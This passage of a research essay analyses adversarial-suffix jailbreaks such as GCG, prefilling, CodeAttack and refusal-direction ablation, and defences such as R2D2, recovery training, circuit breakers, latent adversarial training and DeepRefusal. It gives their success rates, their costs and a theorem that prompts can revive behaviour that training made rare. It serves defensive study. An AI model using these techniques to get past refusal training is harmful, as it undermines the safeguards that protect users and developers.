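The inner maximization finds the most damaging suffix for each request, and the outer minimization adjusts the weights to make the model as resistant as possible to those suffixes, averaged over requests. The best suffix changes whenever the weights do, so the search has to continue throughout training. In 2023, Jain and colleagues instead trained a model on a fixed set of attacks, with poor results.

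In adversarial training for image classifiers, a few gradient steps can approximate the worst-case input, but finding a suffix takes far longer. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, report that generating one GCG suffix for a 7-billion-parameter model takes 20 minutes on an A100, a data-centre chip. Their method, R2D2, saves time by keeping a pool of 180 suffixes and improving them as the model changes. Each of its 500 training updates picks eight suffixes, runs five steps of GCG on each against the current model, and then trains the model on the results. Making eight new suffixes from scratch for every update, 4,000 in all, would take about 1,300 chip-hours, while the whole R2D2 run took 128.

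If p is the probability of the affirmative opening that GCG wants and q is the probability of a fixed refusal, R2D2 minimises

−log(1 − p) − log q,

plus an ordinary training loss on harmless conversations. With p at 0.6 and q at 0.1, the two terms add up to 3.2. If training brings p down to 0.01 and q up to 0.9, they add up to 0.12.

### What R2D2 stopped

Mazeika and colleagues applied R2D2 to the base version of Mistral 7B and compared the result with Zephyr 7B, a chat model built from the same base. The table gives attack success rates on two kinds of request. Contextual requests come with background text, such as personal details for a tailored message. PAIR is a prompt-rewriting attack similar to TAP.

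| Attack | Zephyr, standard requests | R2D2, standard requests | Zephyr, contextual requests | R2D2, contextual requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 1.0% | 86.0% | 48.0% |
| GCG suffix made on the model itself | 90.5% | 0.0% | 90.0% | 21.0% |
| GCG suffix transferred from other models | 78.6% | 0.0% | 82.3% | 0.0% |
| AutoDAN | 97.5% | 10.5% | 96.0% | 43.0% |
| PAIR | 70.0% | 57.5% | 85.0% | 67.0% |
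| TAP | 83.0% | 76.5% | 91.0% | 78.0% |

The second row comes from searches run on the retrained model, so R2D2 protected against new suffixes as well as old ones. Mazeika and colleagues also found that GCG could no longer reach a low loss on it. Over all requests, including some for copyrighted text, GCG's success rate was 5.5%, compared with 69.5% on Zephyr. But TAP's success rate fell only from 66.5% to 60.8%. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that developers may need to train against several different kinds of attack.

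Adding a suffix made R2D2 less likely to comply with contextual requests. It answered 48% of them with nothing added, 21% with a suffix made against it, and none with a transferred suffix. One explanation is that R2D2 learned to refuse prompts that contain suffix-like text, much as a perplexity filter rejects them. If so, training may have added a detector for one family of strings and left much of the underlying weakness in place.

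The effect on usefulness is uncertain. R2D2 scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation, compared with 6.5 for Mistral's own chat model. The two models were trained differently, so the half-point difference doesn't isolate R2D2's effect.

### Safety training that stops after a few tokens

Another approach starts from an explanation of why suffixes work. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of the reply. Suppose the first token of a harmful answer has a probability of 0.5, and the rest has a probability of 0.9 given that token. Training can make the whole answer very unlikely by reducing only the first probability, say to 0.001. Anyone who gets the model past the first token then still has a 90% chance of getting the rest.

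Qi and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base version of the model, which has no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. That rate fell to 2.1% when the researchers started its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot". A few words of refusal are therefore enough to make a model without safety training look safe.

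They also compared the two versions token by token along a set of harmful answers, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(t) log [p(t) ÷ q(t)],

where the sum runs over every possible next token t. In an invented case with two possible tokens, if the chat model gives them probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 and the base model gives 0.3 and 0.7, the divergence is 1.14. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 in one model and 0.85 and 0.15 in the other, it is only 0.01. In the real models, the divergence was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones.

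Qi and colleagues trace this weakness to how developers train models. People who write example answers have no reason to begin with harmful instructions and then refuse. Preference training scores the model's own replies, and once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it rarely writes a harmful beginning that training could penalise.

They therefore wrote such examples deliberately. Each one contains a harmful request x, the first k tokens of a harmful answer h, and then a refusal r. With x′ and y′ standing for a harmless instruction and the model's original answer to it, the training minimises

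0.2 × E[−log p(r | x, h₁, …, h_k)] + 0.8 × E[−log p(y′ | x′)].

Half of the time k is 0, and otherwise it is between 1 and 100. Qi and colleagues used 256 of these recovery examples to retrain Llama-2-7B-Chat.

The retrained model resisted prefilling, in which the attacker writes the start of the reply. When the attacker supplied five harmful tokens, the success rate fell from 42.1% to 2.8%. GCG's success rate fell from 65.6% to 19.0% on AdvBench and from 36.5% to 18.4% on another set of 330 requests. Judges preferred the model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model only slightly less often after retraining, 49.5% of the time compared with 51.8% before.

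Recovery training removed over 90% of the success of prefilling, but only 50% to 70% of that of suffixes. If suffixes worked only by producing an affirmative opening, the two success rates should have fallen by similar proportions. The difference fits Ben-Tov and colleagues' finding that a suffix also helps the attack after the opening is in place.

Later work has extended the idea. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained three models on preferences in stages. This suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method between the 20th and 100th tokens of a reply, and made the models more resistant to prefilling. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal signal of harm grows clearer as a harmful answer continues. The signal appears mainly when a developer inserts the marker tokens that normally open a reply, and barely appears in the answer's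 own tokens. Models may therefore already detect the harm deep into an answer, and lack only a reliable way to act on it.

### Three methods that act on activations

Other methods target the model's internal activations, in the hope of defending against attacks of any form. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) describes retraining a model so that its activations on harmful content no longer resemble the original model's, while its activations on ordinary text stay much the same. A suffix may still prevent a refusal, but the model then tends to produce gibberish instead of a usable harmful answer.

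Latent adversarial training applies the min-max idea to activations. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes it as training a model while disturbing its activations in ways designed to produce unwanted behaviour. With δ as the disturbance, the problem becomes

min_θ E_x [ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} ℓ(θ, x, δ) ].

Activations can change by tiny amounts, so the inner search is quick. *Deep Ignorance* used four search steps per training update. The limit ε also bounds the size of each disturbance, whereas text has no such limit. A model that resists every disturbance up to ε should resist any suffix whose effect on the disturbed activations is that small, whatever its words. But a suffix's effect could exceed ε.

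DeepRefusal, from Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, uses the refusal direction r̂. During training, it replaces an activation h with

h′ = h − QM r̂(r̂ · h),

where Q and M are each 1 with probability 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Q is drawn for each layer and M for each token within it, so the method removes the direction from about a quarter of the activations. The model has to learn to refuse anyway. DeepRefusal also uses recovery examples like those of Qi and colleagues. Training took about 45 minutes on one A100.

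Xie and colleagues compared these methods on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The first four columns give attack success rates, and the last gives the share of harmless but suspicious-sounding prompts that the model refused. CodeAttack moves the request into a programming task.

| Version of Llama 3 | GCG | CodeAttack | Prefilling | Original refusal direction removed | MT-Bench | Harmless prompts refused |
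|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 24% | 87.1% | 86.8% | 92.5% | 6.89 | Not reported |
| More refusal training | 62% | 58.8% | 82.7% | 70.8% | 6.27 | 39.5% |
| With recovery examples | 50% | 46.7% | 3.0% | 76.6% | 6.28 | 20.0% |
| With random removal of the direction | 50% | 5.2% | 83.7% | 0.2% | 5.62 | Not reported |
| DeepRefusal (both) | 2% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 5.94 | 29.0% |
| Circuit breakers | 0% | 45.7% | 0.6% | 48.0% | 6.79 | 16.5% |
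| Latent adversarial training | 2% | 49.2% | 0.0% | 87.5% | 6.52 | 28.5% |

Xie and colleagues probably made new GCG suffixes for each version of the model. Extra refusal training raised the GCG rate from 24% to 62%, which would be surprising if they had reused suffixes from the unmodified model. They tested GCG on at most 100 requests, but three runs with different seeds gave a similar ranking.

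### How general the repairs are

Circuit breakers and latent adversarial training nearly eliminated GCG's success, but CodeAttack still succeeded almost half the time. Both methods therefore work against more than known suffixes, but not against every attack. Results also varied between models, with circuit breakers reducing GCG's success to 0% on Mistral and Gemma but only from 34% to 24% on Llama 2. DeepRefusal reduced GCG's success to 8% or less on all four models, but CodeAttack still succeeded 73.5% of the time on Mistral.

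The best evidence about causes comes from testing the two parts of DeepRefusal separately. Training with recovery examples alone nearly stopped prefilling, and training with random removal of the refusal direction alone nearly stopped attacks that delete that direction, but GCG succeeded half of the time against either version. When the two parts were combined, it succeeded 2% of the time. Suffixes may therefore have at least two ways to succeed against this model, so blocking one still leaves the other. A single weakness that needs a stronger repair could also produce these results.

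These results complicate the claim by Yu and colleagues that attacks share one mechanism, the weakening of the refusal direction. Random removal made the model almost immune to losing that direction, but not to suffixes. After latent adversarial training, the model resisted suffixes, but removing the direction still produced harmful answers to 87.5% of requests. Dependence on the refusal direction and vulnerability to GCG are therefore at least partly separate. When Xie and colleagues tested a variant of DeepRefusal that recalculates the direction during training, as Yu and colleagues do, GCG succeeded 14% of the time. Because this was a variant of DeepRefusal, it isn't a full test of the earlier method.

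DeepRefusal trains with a single direction, but the retrained Llama 3 also kept refusing when Xie and colleagues removed directions built with the methods of Wollschläger and colleagues. The model seems to have learned something more general than how to compensate for the loss of one direction.

### What the repairs cost

DeepRefusal lowered Llama 3's MT-Bench score by 0.95 points, though extra refusal training alone accounted for 0.62 of that. It also lowered the model's score on school mathematics from 75.4% to 72.4%. Latent adversarial training lowered the mathematics score more, to 60.4%.

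More frequent removal made GCG succeed less often but made the model refuse more harmless prompts. With a removal probability of 0.1, GCG succeeded 34% of the time and the model refused 22% of harmless prompts. At 0.5, GCG succeeded 2% of the time and the model refused 28.5% of harmless prompts. At 1, GCG never succeeded, but the model refused 49.5% of harmless prompts.

It is harder to establish how much circuit breakers reduce a model's performance on ordinary tasks. Xie and colleagues report that circuit breakers lowered Llama 3's mathematics score to 42.84%, but that score and the general knowledge score are identical to those in the table's Mistral row, so they may be a copying error. *AnchorRep* (2026) reports that the publicly released circuit-breaker version of Llama 3 scored 0.76 points above the original on MT-Bench, while a version retrained from the official recipe scored 0.18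 points below it. The retrained version is the better guide to how the method affects performance.

A developer can also strengthen refusal without retraining. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) found a feature in Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini that affects refusal, and held it at a high value while the model answered. The table shows the effect of two settings and of a system prompt that told the model to consider safety.

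| Measure | Unmodified | System prompt | Feature at 10 | Feature at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts refused | 58.3% | 69.5% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Success of an attack over several messages | 55.9% | 29.4% | 42.7% | 32.6% |
| Safe prompts refused | 6.0% | 18.1% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| General knowledge score | 68.8% | 68.0% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| School mathematics score | 82.5% | 83.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

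The model never refused the knowledge and mathematics questions, so refusals did not cause its lower scores on them. Steering seems to have disrupted other abilities that share the feature. A simple instruction did better against the multi-message attack, with much smaller side effects. These tests show the side effects of strengthening refusal in this way, but they didn't include adversarial suffixes, so they don't show whether it would stop GCG.

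### New suffixes are only part of the test

The best of these repairs are a clear improvement by the standard of the 2016 image experiment. R2D2, latent adversarial training and DeepRefusal stopped most new suffixes made against the repaired models, and circuit breakers did the same on three of four models. Ben-Tov and colleagues, however, tested suppression of the suffix's influence only against suffixes made on unprotected models.

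Searching for new suffixes against the retrained model is still a limited test if the search uses the same method and tries to make the model begin its reply in the same way. R2D2, for example, directly trains the model to make that kind of opening unlikely. An attack designed around the retraining could still succeed where ordinary GCG fails.

*Revisiting JBShield* (2026) cites evidence that tests without adaptive attacks systematically overestimate robustness, including for defences based on internal representations. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks fully or substantially broke 12 well-known defences of various kinds. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) reached a 100% success rate against circuit-breaker models with attacks that were not restricted to text, but cautioned that the result might not carry over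 directly to realistic attacks.

Researchers are still refining the methods. *Deep Ignorance* found that adding latent adversarial training to circuit breakers made little difference overall, but tended to help against some attacks on the input. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) reduces the computation needed for latent adversarial training, which could let developers train against stronger attacks. The paper tested the method on language models used as classifiers, so its effect on refusal in open-ended conversation remains unknown.

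## What can be inferred about the number of vulnerabilities, and who gains when they are shared?

A universal suffix shows that a model has at least one weakness affecting many requests, but not how many others it has or whether they are equally broad. The number matters because fixing one weakness protects a model far better if it has three than if it has three thousand.

Schneier (2014), in *Disclosing vs. Hoarding Vulnerabilities*, raised the same question about ordinary software while discussing whether governments should fix the flaws they find or keep them for use against rivals. He argued that the answer depends on how common flaws are. Goldsmith (2014), in *Schneier on Hoarding v. Patching Vulnerabilities*, quotes his reasoning that if flaws are sparse, every fix improves security, even when a rival already knows about the flaw, but if they are dense, attackers can use another one.

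The evidence from software is mixed. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, could not rule out that people keep finding flaws in a program at a constant rate for years, which would mean that fixes hardly deplete the supply. Ozment, in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, cites newer data from the operating system OpenBSD that do show depletion, though it starts later and is slower than he first calculated. Errata Security's *Vulns are sparse, code is dense* (2016) suggests that flaws are sparse within any well-studied program, but that new programs add flaws faster than anyone removes them. In the equivalent case for language models, a developer would fix nearly all the weaknesses of one model while other models kept appearing with weaknesses of their own.

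### From one universal suffix to a count of weaknesses

GCG's universal search keeps the tokens that lower the total loss over many requests. If a model had 1,000 weaknesses and only five were broad, the search would favour those five, and a researcher who looked only at its results would conclude that weaknesses are usually broad. To get a fairer sample, the researcher could search for suffixes on single requests chosen at random, keep every suffix that worked on its own request, and count how many unrelated requests it also worked on. Ben-Tov and colleagues' collection of suffixes comes close to such a sample, and the suffixes in it varied widely in universality.

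The number of vulnerabilities also depends on whether one counts strings or causes. Good published a standard method, which he credited to Turing, for estimating how much of a population a sample has missed. If s classes turn up exactly once in n observations, the chance that the next observation belongs to a new class is about s ÷ n. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, apply this method to software testing and show that s ÷ n overestimates this chance on average.

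Suppose a researcher collects 200 different working suffixes, and tests inside the model trace 150 of them to one cause, 46 to a second, and the other four to a separate cause each. If each string is its own class, every class appears once, so s ÷ n is 1, which predicts that the next suffix will be new. If each cause is a class, s ÷ n is 4 ÷ 200, so only about 2% of further suffixes should reveal a new cause. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) had the same problem on an unrelated subject. When it defined classes finely, nearly every item counted as new and the supply looked endless. Estimating how often new suffixes reveal new causes would take a large sample in which researchers identify the cause of each success, for example by repeating the knockout test on each suffix. No one has published such a sample for a large model.

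Many causes may remain even when the chance of finding a new one is low. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas point out that ten defects in an obscure menu threaten fewer users than one on the sign-in screen. A model could likewise have dozens of causes that GCG almost never reaches.

Transfer results raise a different difficulty because the models are not independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models agreed more, even across companies. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82.

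If N models have an average correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as

N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found a correlation of 0.68 between the errors of agents running on the same model, so ten of them were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. If success with suffixes had a correlation of only 0.2 between models, a test on 20 models would still be worth about four.

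These correlations are between wrong answers, and failures to refuse may not be correlated in the same way. They also depend on the baseline used for comparison. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that excess agreement can't be measured without choosing a model of independence and a set of questions. Two models may agree on a wrong answer because they share a flaw, or because the mistake is easy to make. For suffixes, the comparison should account for some requests being easier to attack than others. It should also include models trained on different data and with different refusal training, since 20 descendants of the same few models can't show that a weakness is common to language models in general.

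Finally, a repair may fix the cause that a search finds and leave others that nobody looked for. The estimate s ÷ n applies only to the source of the sample, so when a program such as GCG generates the test inputs, the estimate covers what that program is likely to find. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas also consider defects hidden behind other defects. They reason that a hidden defect can't affect more users than the one in front of it, since users must get past the first to reach the second. That works for ordinary users, but an attacker who is blocked by the first defect will look for a way around it.

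An attack's failure on a repaired model is therefore good evidence that the repair worked only if the attack would probably have succeeded had a weakness remained. In an example from *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), an attack succeeds 90% of the time on an unsafe model and 10% of the time on a safe one, so a single failure is nine times as likely when the model is safe. If the attack succeeded equally often on both, its failure would be no evidence. GCG is a weak test of R2D2 because R2D2 trains directly against the opening words that GCG tries to produce, so GCG could fail even if other weaknesses remained. A better sample would include new attacks that use several unrelated methods and come from people who know how the repair works.

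### Behaviour made rare but not removed

A mathematical result seems to favour the reuse reading. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that if training only makes a bad behaviour rare, some prompt can bring it back. They treat the model as a mixture of two sources of text,

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊,

where P₋ behaves badly, P₊ behaves well, and α is the weight of the bad source before anyone enters a prompt. A scoring function rates each sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good).

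The proof requires three conditions. The weight α must be above zero. The bad source's average score must be at most γ, a negative number, for every prompt. The two sources must also stay distinguishable, meaning that each further sentence from the bad source raises the logarithm of P₋ ÷ P₊ by more than β on average.

The argument is then an application of Bayes' rule. After a prompt s, the odds that the model is continuing as the bad source are

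[α ÷ (1 − α)] × [P₋(s) ÷ P₊(s)].

A sentence typical of the bad source multiplies these odds by about e^β, so enough such sentences will overcome any starting weight above zero. Wolf and colleagues prove that some prompt of

(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences brings the model's average score below γ + ε. Their experiments with Llama models suggest values of 18 to 30 for log 1/α and 5 to 20 for β. With log 1/α at 20, the bad source starts with a weight of about two in a billion. If β is 10 and ε is 0.1, the formula gives 2.4, so three sentences are enough. Making the behaviour a thousand times rarer adds only 0.7 of a sentence.

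Preference training may even make some behaviours easier to bring out. Wolf and colleagues estimated that β was about five times as large in a model after preference training as before it. They conjecture that the training made the bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out with a prompt.

The theorem doesn't establish how many practical routes an attacker has. A second result in the paper shows that most prompts work if they are long enough and come from the bad source. With the same values and a typical spread in the log ratio, a ten-sentence prompt from that source would succeed at least 95% of the time. This implies that an enormous number of strings work, but they all do so in the same way, by shifting weight to the bad source. A defender could therefore accept the theorem and still think the vulnerabilities have few causes.

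Attackers also can't sample from the bad source, because nobody can separate it from the rest of the model. As a stand-in, Wolf and colleagues used a copy of Llama 2 that they had trained to be disagreeable. Text from this copy shifted the ordinary chat model within a few sentences. But taking on a disagreeable persona is easier than giving accurate instructions for a crime, and the theorem covers only the next sentence of the reply. It also doesn't apply to a model in which α is exactly zero, or to a separate filter that can block every reply. *Mission Impossible* (2024) instead assumes that an attacker can move the model's output only a limited distance towards harmful text. Under this assumption, a model that starts further away than that limit is safe, even if harmful replies remain possible. Experiments would be needed to tell which assumption better describes GCG.

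### One hundred attempts against a repair

Suppose a repair stops 99% of fresh suffixes. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

If every suffix depends on one cause and the repair removes it, the attacker's chance of success is zero however many suffixes they try. Measured success rates are seldom exactly zero, though, so it matters how the remaining successes are distributed. The table gives three invented cases in which a new suffix works on a randomly chosen request 1% of the time. The entries show the share of requests on which at least one of the attacker's suffixes works.

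| Where the remaining successes lie | Correlation between attempts | 1 suffix | 10 suffixes | 100 suffixes | 1,000 suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every request is open to 1% of suffixes | 0 | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| One request in ten is open to 10% of suffixes | 0.09 | 1% | 6.5% | 10% | 10% |
| One request in 100 is open to every suffix | 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

A developer who tested one suffix per request would report that the repair was 99% effective in all three cases. In the top row, the repair only delays an attacker who can keep searching. In the bottom row, it has removed the weakness for 99 requests out of 100, and further searching does not help. Even a correlation of 0.09 reduces the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds from 63% to 10%.

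Attempts seem to be correlated on models that nobody has repaired in this way, since the suffixes from the 2023 experiment tended to succeed on the same requests to GPT-4. But a repair might remove exactly the successes that suffixes share, leaving ones that are closer to independent. To find out, developers would have to try many new suffixes on each request and publish the results for each request separately.

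*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) analysed repeated random jailbreak attempts on 159 harmful prompts. For any one prompt, the chance that every attempt failed shrank exponentially with the number of attempts, as it would if the attempts were independent. The chance of at least one success, averaged over all prompts, approached 100% much more slowly because a small group of prompts had very low success rates. Llama 3 8B was an exception, since attempts eventually succeeded on every prompt. The attacks used random variations of each prompt rather than optimised suffixes, so the pattern may differ for GCG.

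Kaur calculates that 299 trials without a success are enough to rule out a 1% success rate at the usual 5% level, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. This assumes that the trials are roughly independent, and 299 suffixes from similar searches may not be. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from small tests to up to a thousand times more queries, and *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses 30% of a set of reworded harmful requests to predict the worst cases in the other 70%. Both methods assume that later queries are of the same kind as earlier ones, but an attacker has good reason to try different kinds.

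Universality is also a correlation, but between requests rather than between suffixes. Suppose one suffix in 100 works on every request and the rest work on none. An attacker who tries 100 suffixes on one request still has a 63% chance of finding one that works, and can then use it on every other request without searching again. Universality therefore helps the attacker, unlike correlation between suffixes on the same request, which helps the defender.

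### What a discovery opens and a repair closes

We can compare what attackers and defenders gain by counting pairs of a request and a model. Suppose there are 100 requests and ten models, four open and six commercial. An attacker finds a suffix on one of the open models that works for 60 requests on that model and 20 on each of the other nine, so it works for 60 + 9 × 20 = 240 pairs. Suppose also that a good repair stops 95% of new suffixes on any model that receives it, and that without the repair the next suffix would work as well as the first.

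| Response by developers | Pairs opened by the next suffix |
|---|---|
| None | 240 |
| Block the known string on all ten models | 240 |
| Repair only the model used for the search | 183 |
| Repair the six commercial models | 126 |
| Repair all ten models | 12 |

Blocking the string stops it from working on all 240 pairs, but does not stop the next string. Fixing the cause is far more useful, provided that the fix reaches every model with the weakness. That depends largely on competing companies, which have to learn of the fix, find that it works on their own models, and accept its side effects.

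Open models help both attackers and defenders. An attacker can run GCG on one for weeks without any company noticing. Defenders can use the same weights to trace how suffixes work, and researchers produced most of the evidence on internal mechanisms this way. Defenders still have the harder task in one respect, because a fix has to hold for every request that matters, and an attacker may need only one that gets past it.

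### Shared systems and shared failures

Economists and computer scientists study this problem as algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The worry comes from farming, where one pathogen can destroy a whole region planted with a single crop. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) show that a shared algorithm can do harm even without such a shock. In their model, two firms take turns hiring from one pool of candidates. If both use the same ranking, the second firm gets the next name on the list, along with any mistake the list contains, whereas its own ranking would provide an independent assessment. The total quality of the hires can therefore fall even if the shared ranking is more accurate than either private one and each firm does better by adopting it.

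This theorem doesn't carry over to suffixes, because the loss comes from competition for the same candidates, and models don't compete for requests in that way. The older worry about a pathogen is the closer parallel. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, offer a way to measure it:

H = (share of cases in which every system fails) ÷ (product of the systems' failure rates).

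Suppose a suffix works on 20% of requests for each of three models. If its successes were independent across models, it would work on all three for 0.8% of requests. If it works on all three for 8% of requests, ten times that rate, H is 10.

Bommasani and colleagues expected systems with shared components to fail the same people more often. Sharing training data usually had that effect, but sharing a large pretrained model did not always. Image classifiers built on one such model failed the same people less often than classifiers trained from scratch on a small dataset, perhaps because broader training kept them from learning that dataset's quirks. A common origin is therefore not reliable evidence that systems will share failures, as the lack of transfer between two sizes of Llama 2 also suggests.

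More variety between models would not necessarily make them safer. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) warns against relying on the farming analogy, and finds that considerations about information favour many algorithms over one only if the single algorithm is no better than the others. If ten models each have a 20% chance of a serious weakness, and the weaknesses are independent, there is an 89% chance that at least one model is vulnerable but almost no chance that all ten are. If the ten models share one defence instead, there is a 20% chance that all of them are vulnerable and an 80% chance that none is. Two models are vulnerable on average either way. Variety helps someone who wants a single dangerous answer and will look for the weakest model, while a shared weakness is more useful to someone who wants to hijack many products at once.

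### Disclosure, speed and old copies

In *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'*, Schneier argues that secrecy protects people only if attackers can't find flaws themselves and companies fix flaws that the public doesn't know about. The first condition is doubtful for suffixes, because the search method is public. Keeping a particular suffix secret still stops people who could copy it but couldn't run the search. Describing the cause, or giving the suffix privately to developers, lets developers start a repair without helping people who would copy the suffix.

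The speed of a repair matters as much as the number of models it reaches. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add a filter or replace the model for every user at once. Retraining takes longer because the company also has to check what else the training has changed. Until the repair is in place, the suffix works for anyone who has it. Rapid-response filters could shorten this period, but only after someone notices the attack.

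The developer of an open model can release a repaired version, but people who downloaded the old one can keep it. They can train away its refusals without needing a suffix, so the old copy is most useful to them for finding suffixes that work on commercial models. A repair that removes the shared weaknesses from commercial models can therefore protect them, even while people still have the old weights.

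### The best case for each reading

The repair reading is most persuasive about lasting effects, because fixing a cause disables every string that relies on it. Several retraining methods have already cut the success rate of new GCG suffixes to nearly zero. If failures are strongly correlated, as in the bottom row of the table of attempts, attackers gain nothing by searching longer.

However, these results mostly concern one kind of search. Prompt-rewriting attacks still worked on R2D2, and CodeAttack still worked on models with circuit breakers. Both defenses removed some causes of vulnerability, but neither result shows what fraction of all the causes was removed. A developer would need to try attacks from many unrelated methods and sort them by cause before claiming that few causes remain.

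The reuse reading depends on attackers having an easier task than developers. An attacker only has to succeed once, can search in private, and can share the result with thousands of people for free. Developers have to coordinate repairs across many models, including some that they can't change. Wolf and colleagues' theorem also implies that making a behaviour rarer doesn't necessarily prevent prompts from eliciting it.

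But the attacker's advantage depends on vulnerabilities being shared, which the defender also exploits. A suffix that has to be found again for every model and after every update takes much more effort and reaches far fewer targets. The theorem shows that a prompt exists, not that GCG or any other practical search will find it. And if a commercial developer does fix a cause of these vulnerabilities, an attacker can no longer get back in by rerunning the search with a new random seed and has to find a cause that the repair missed.
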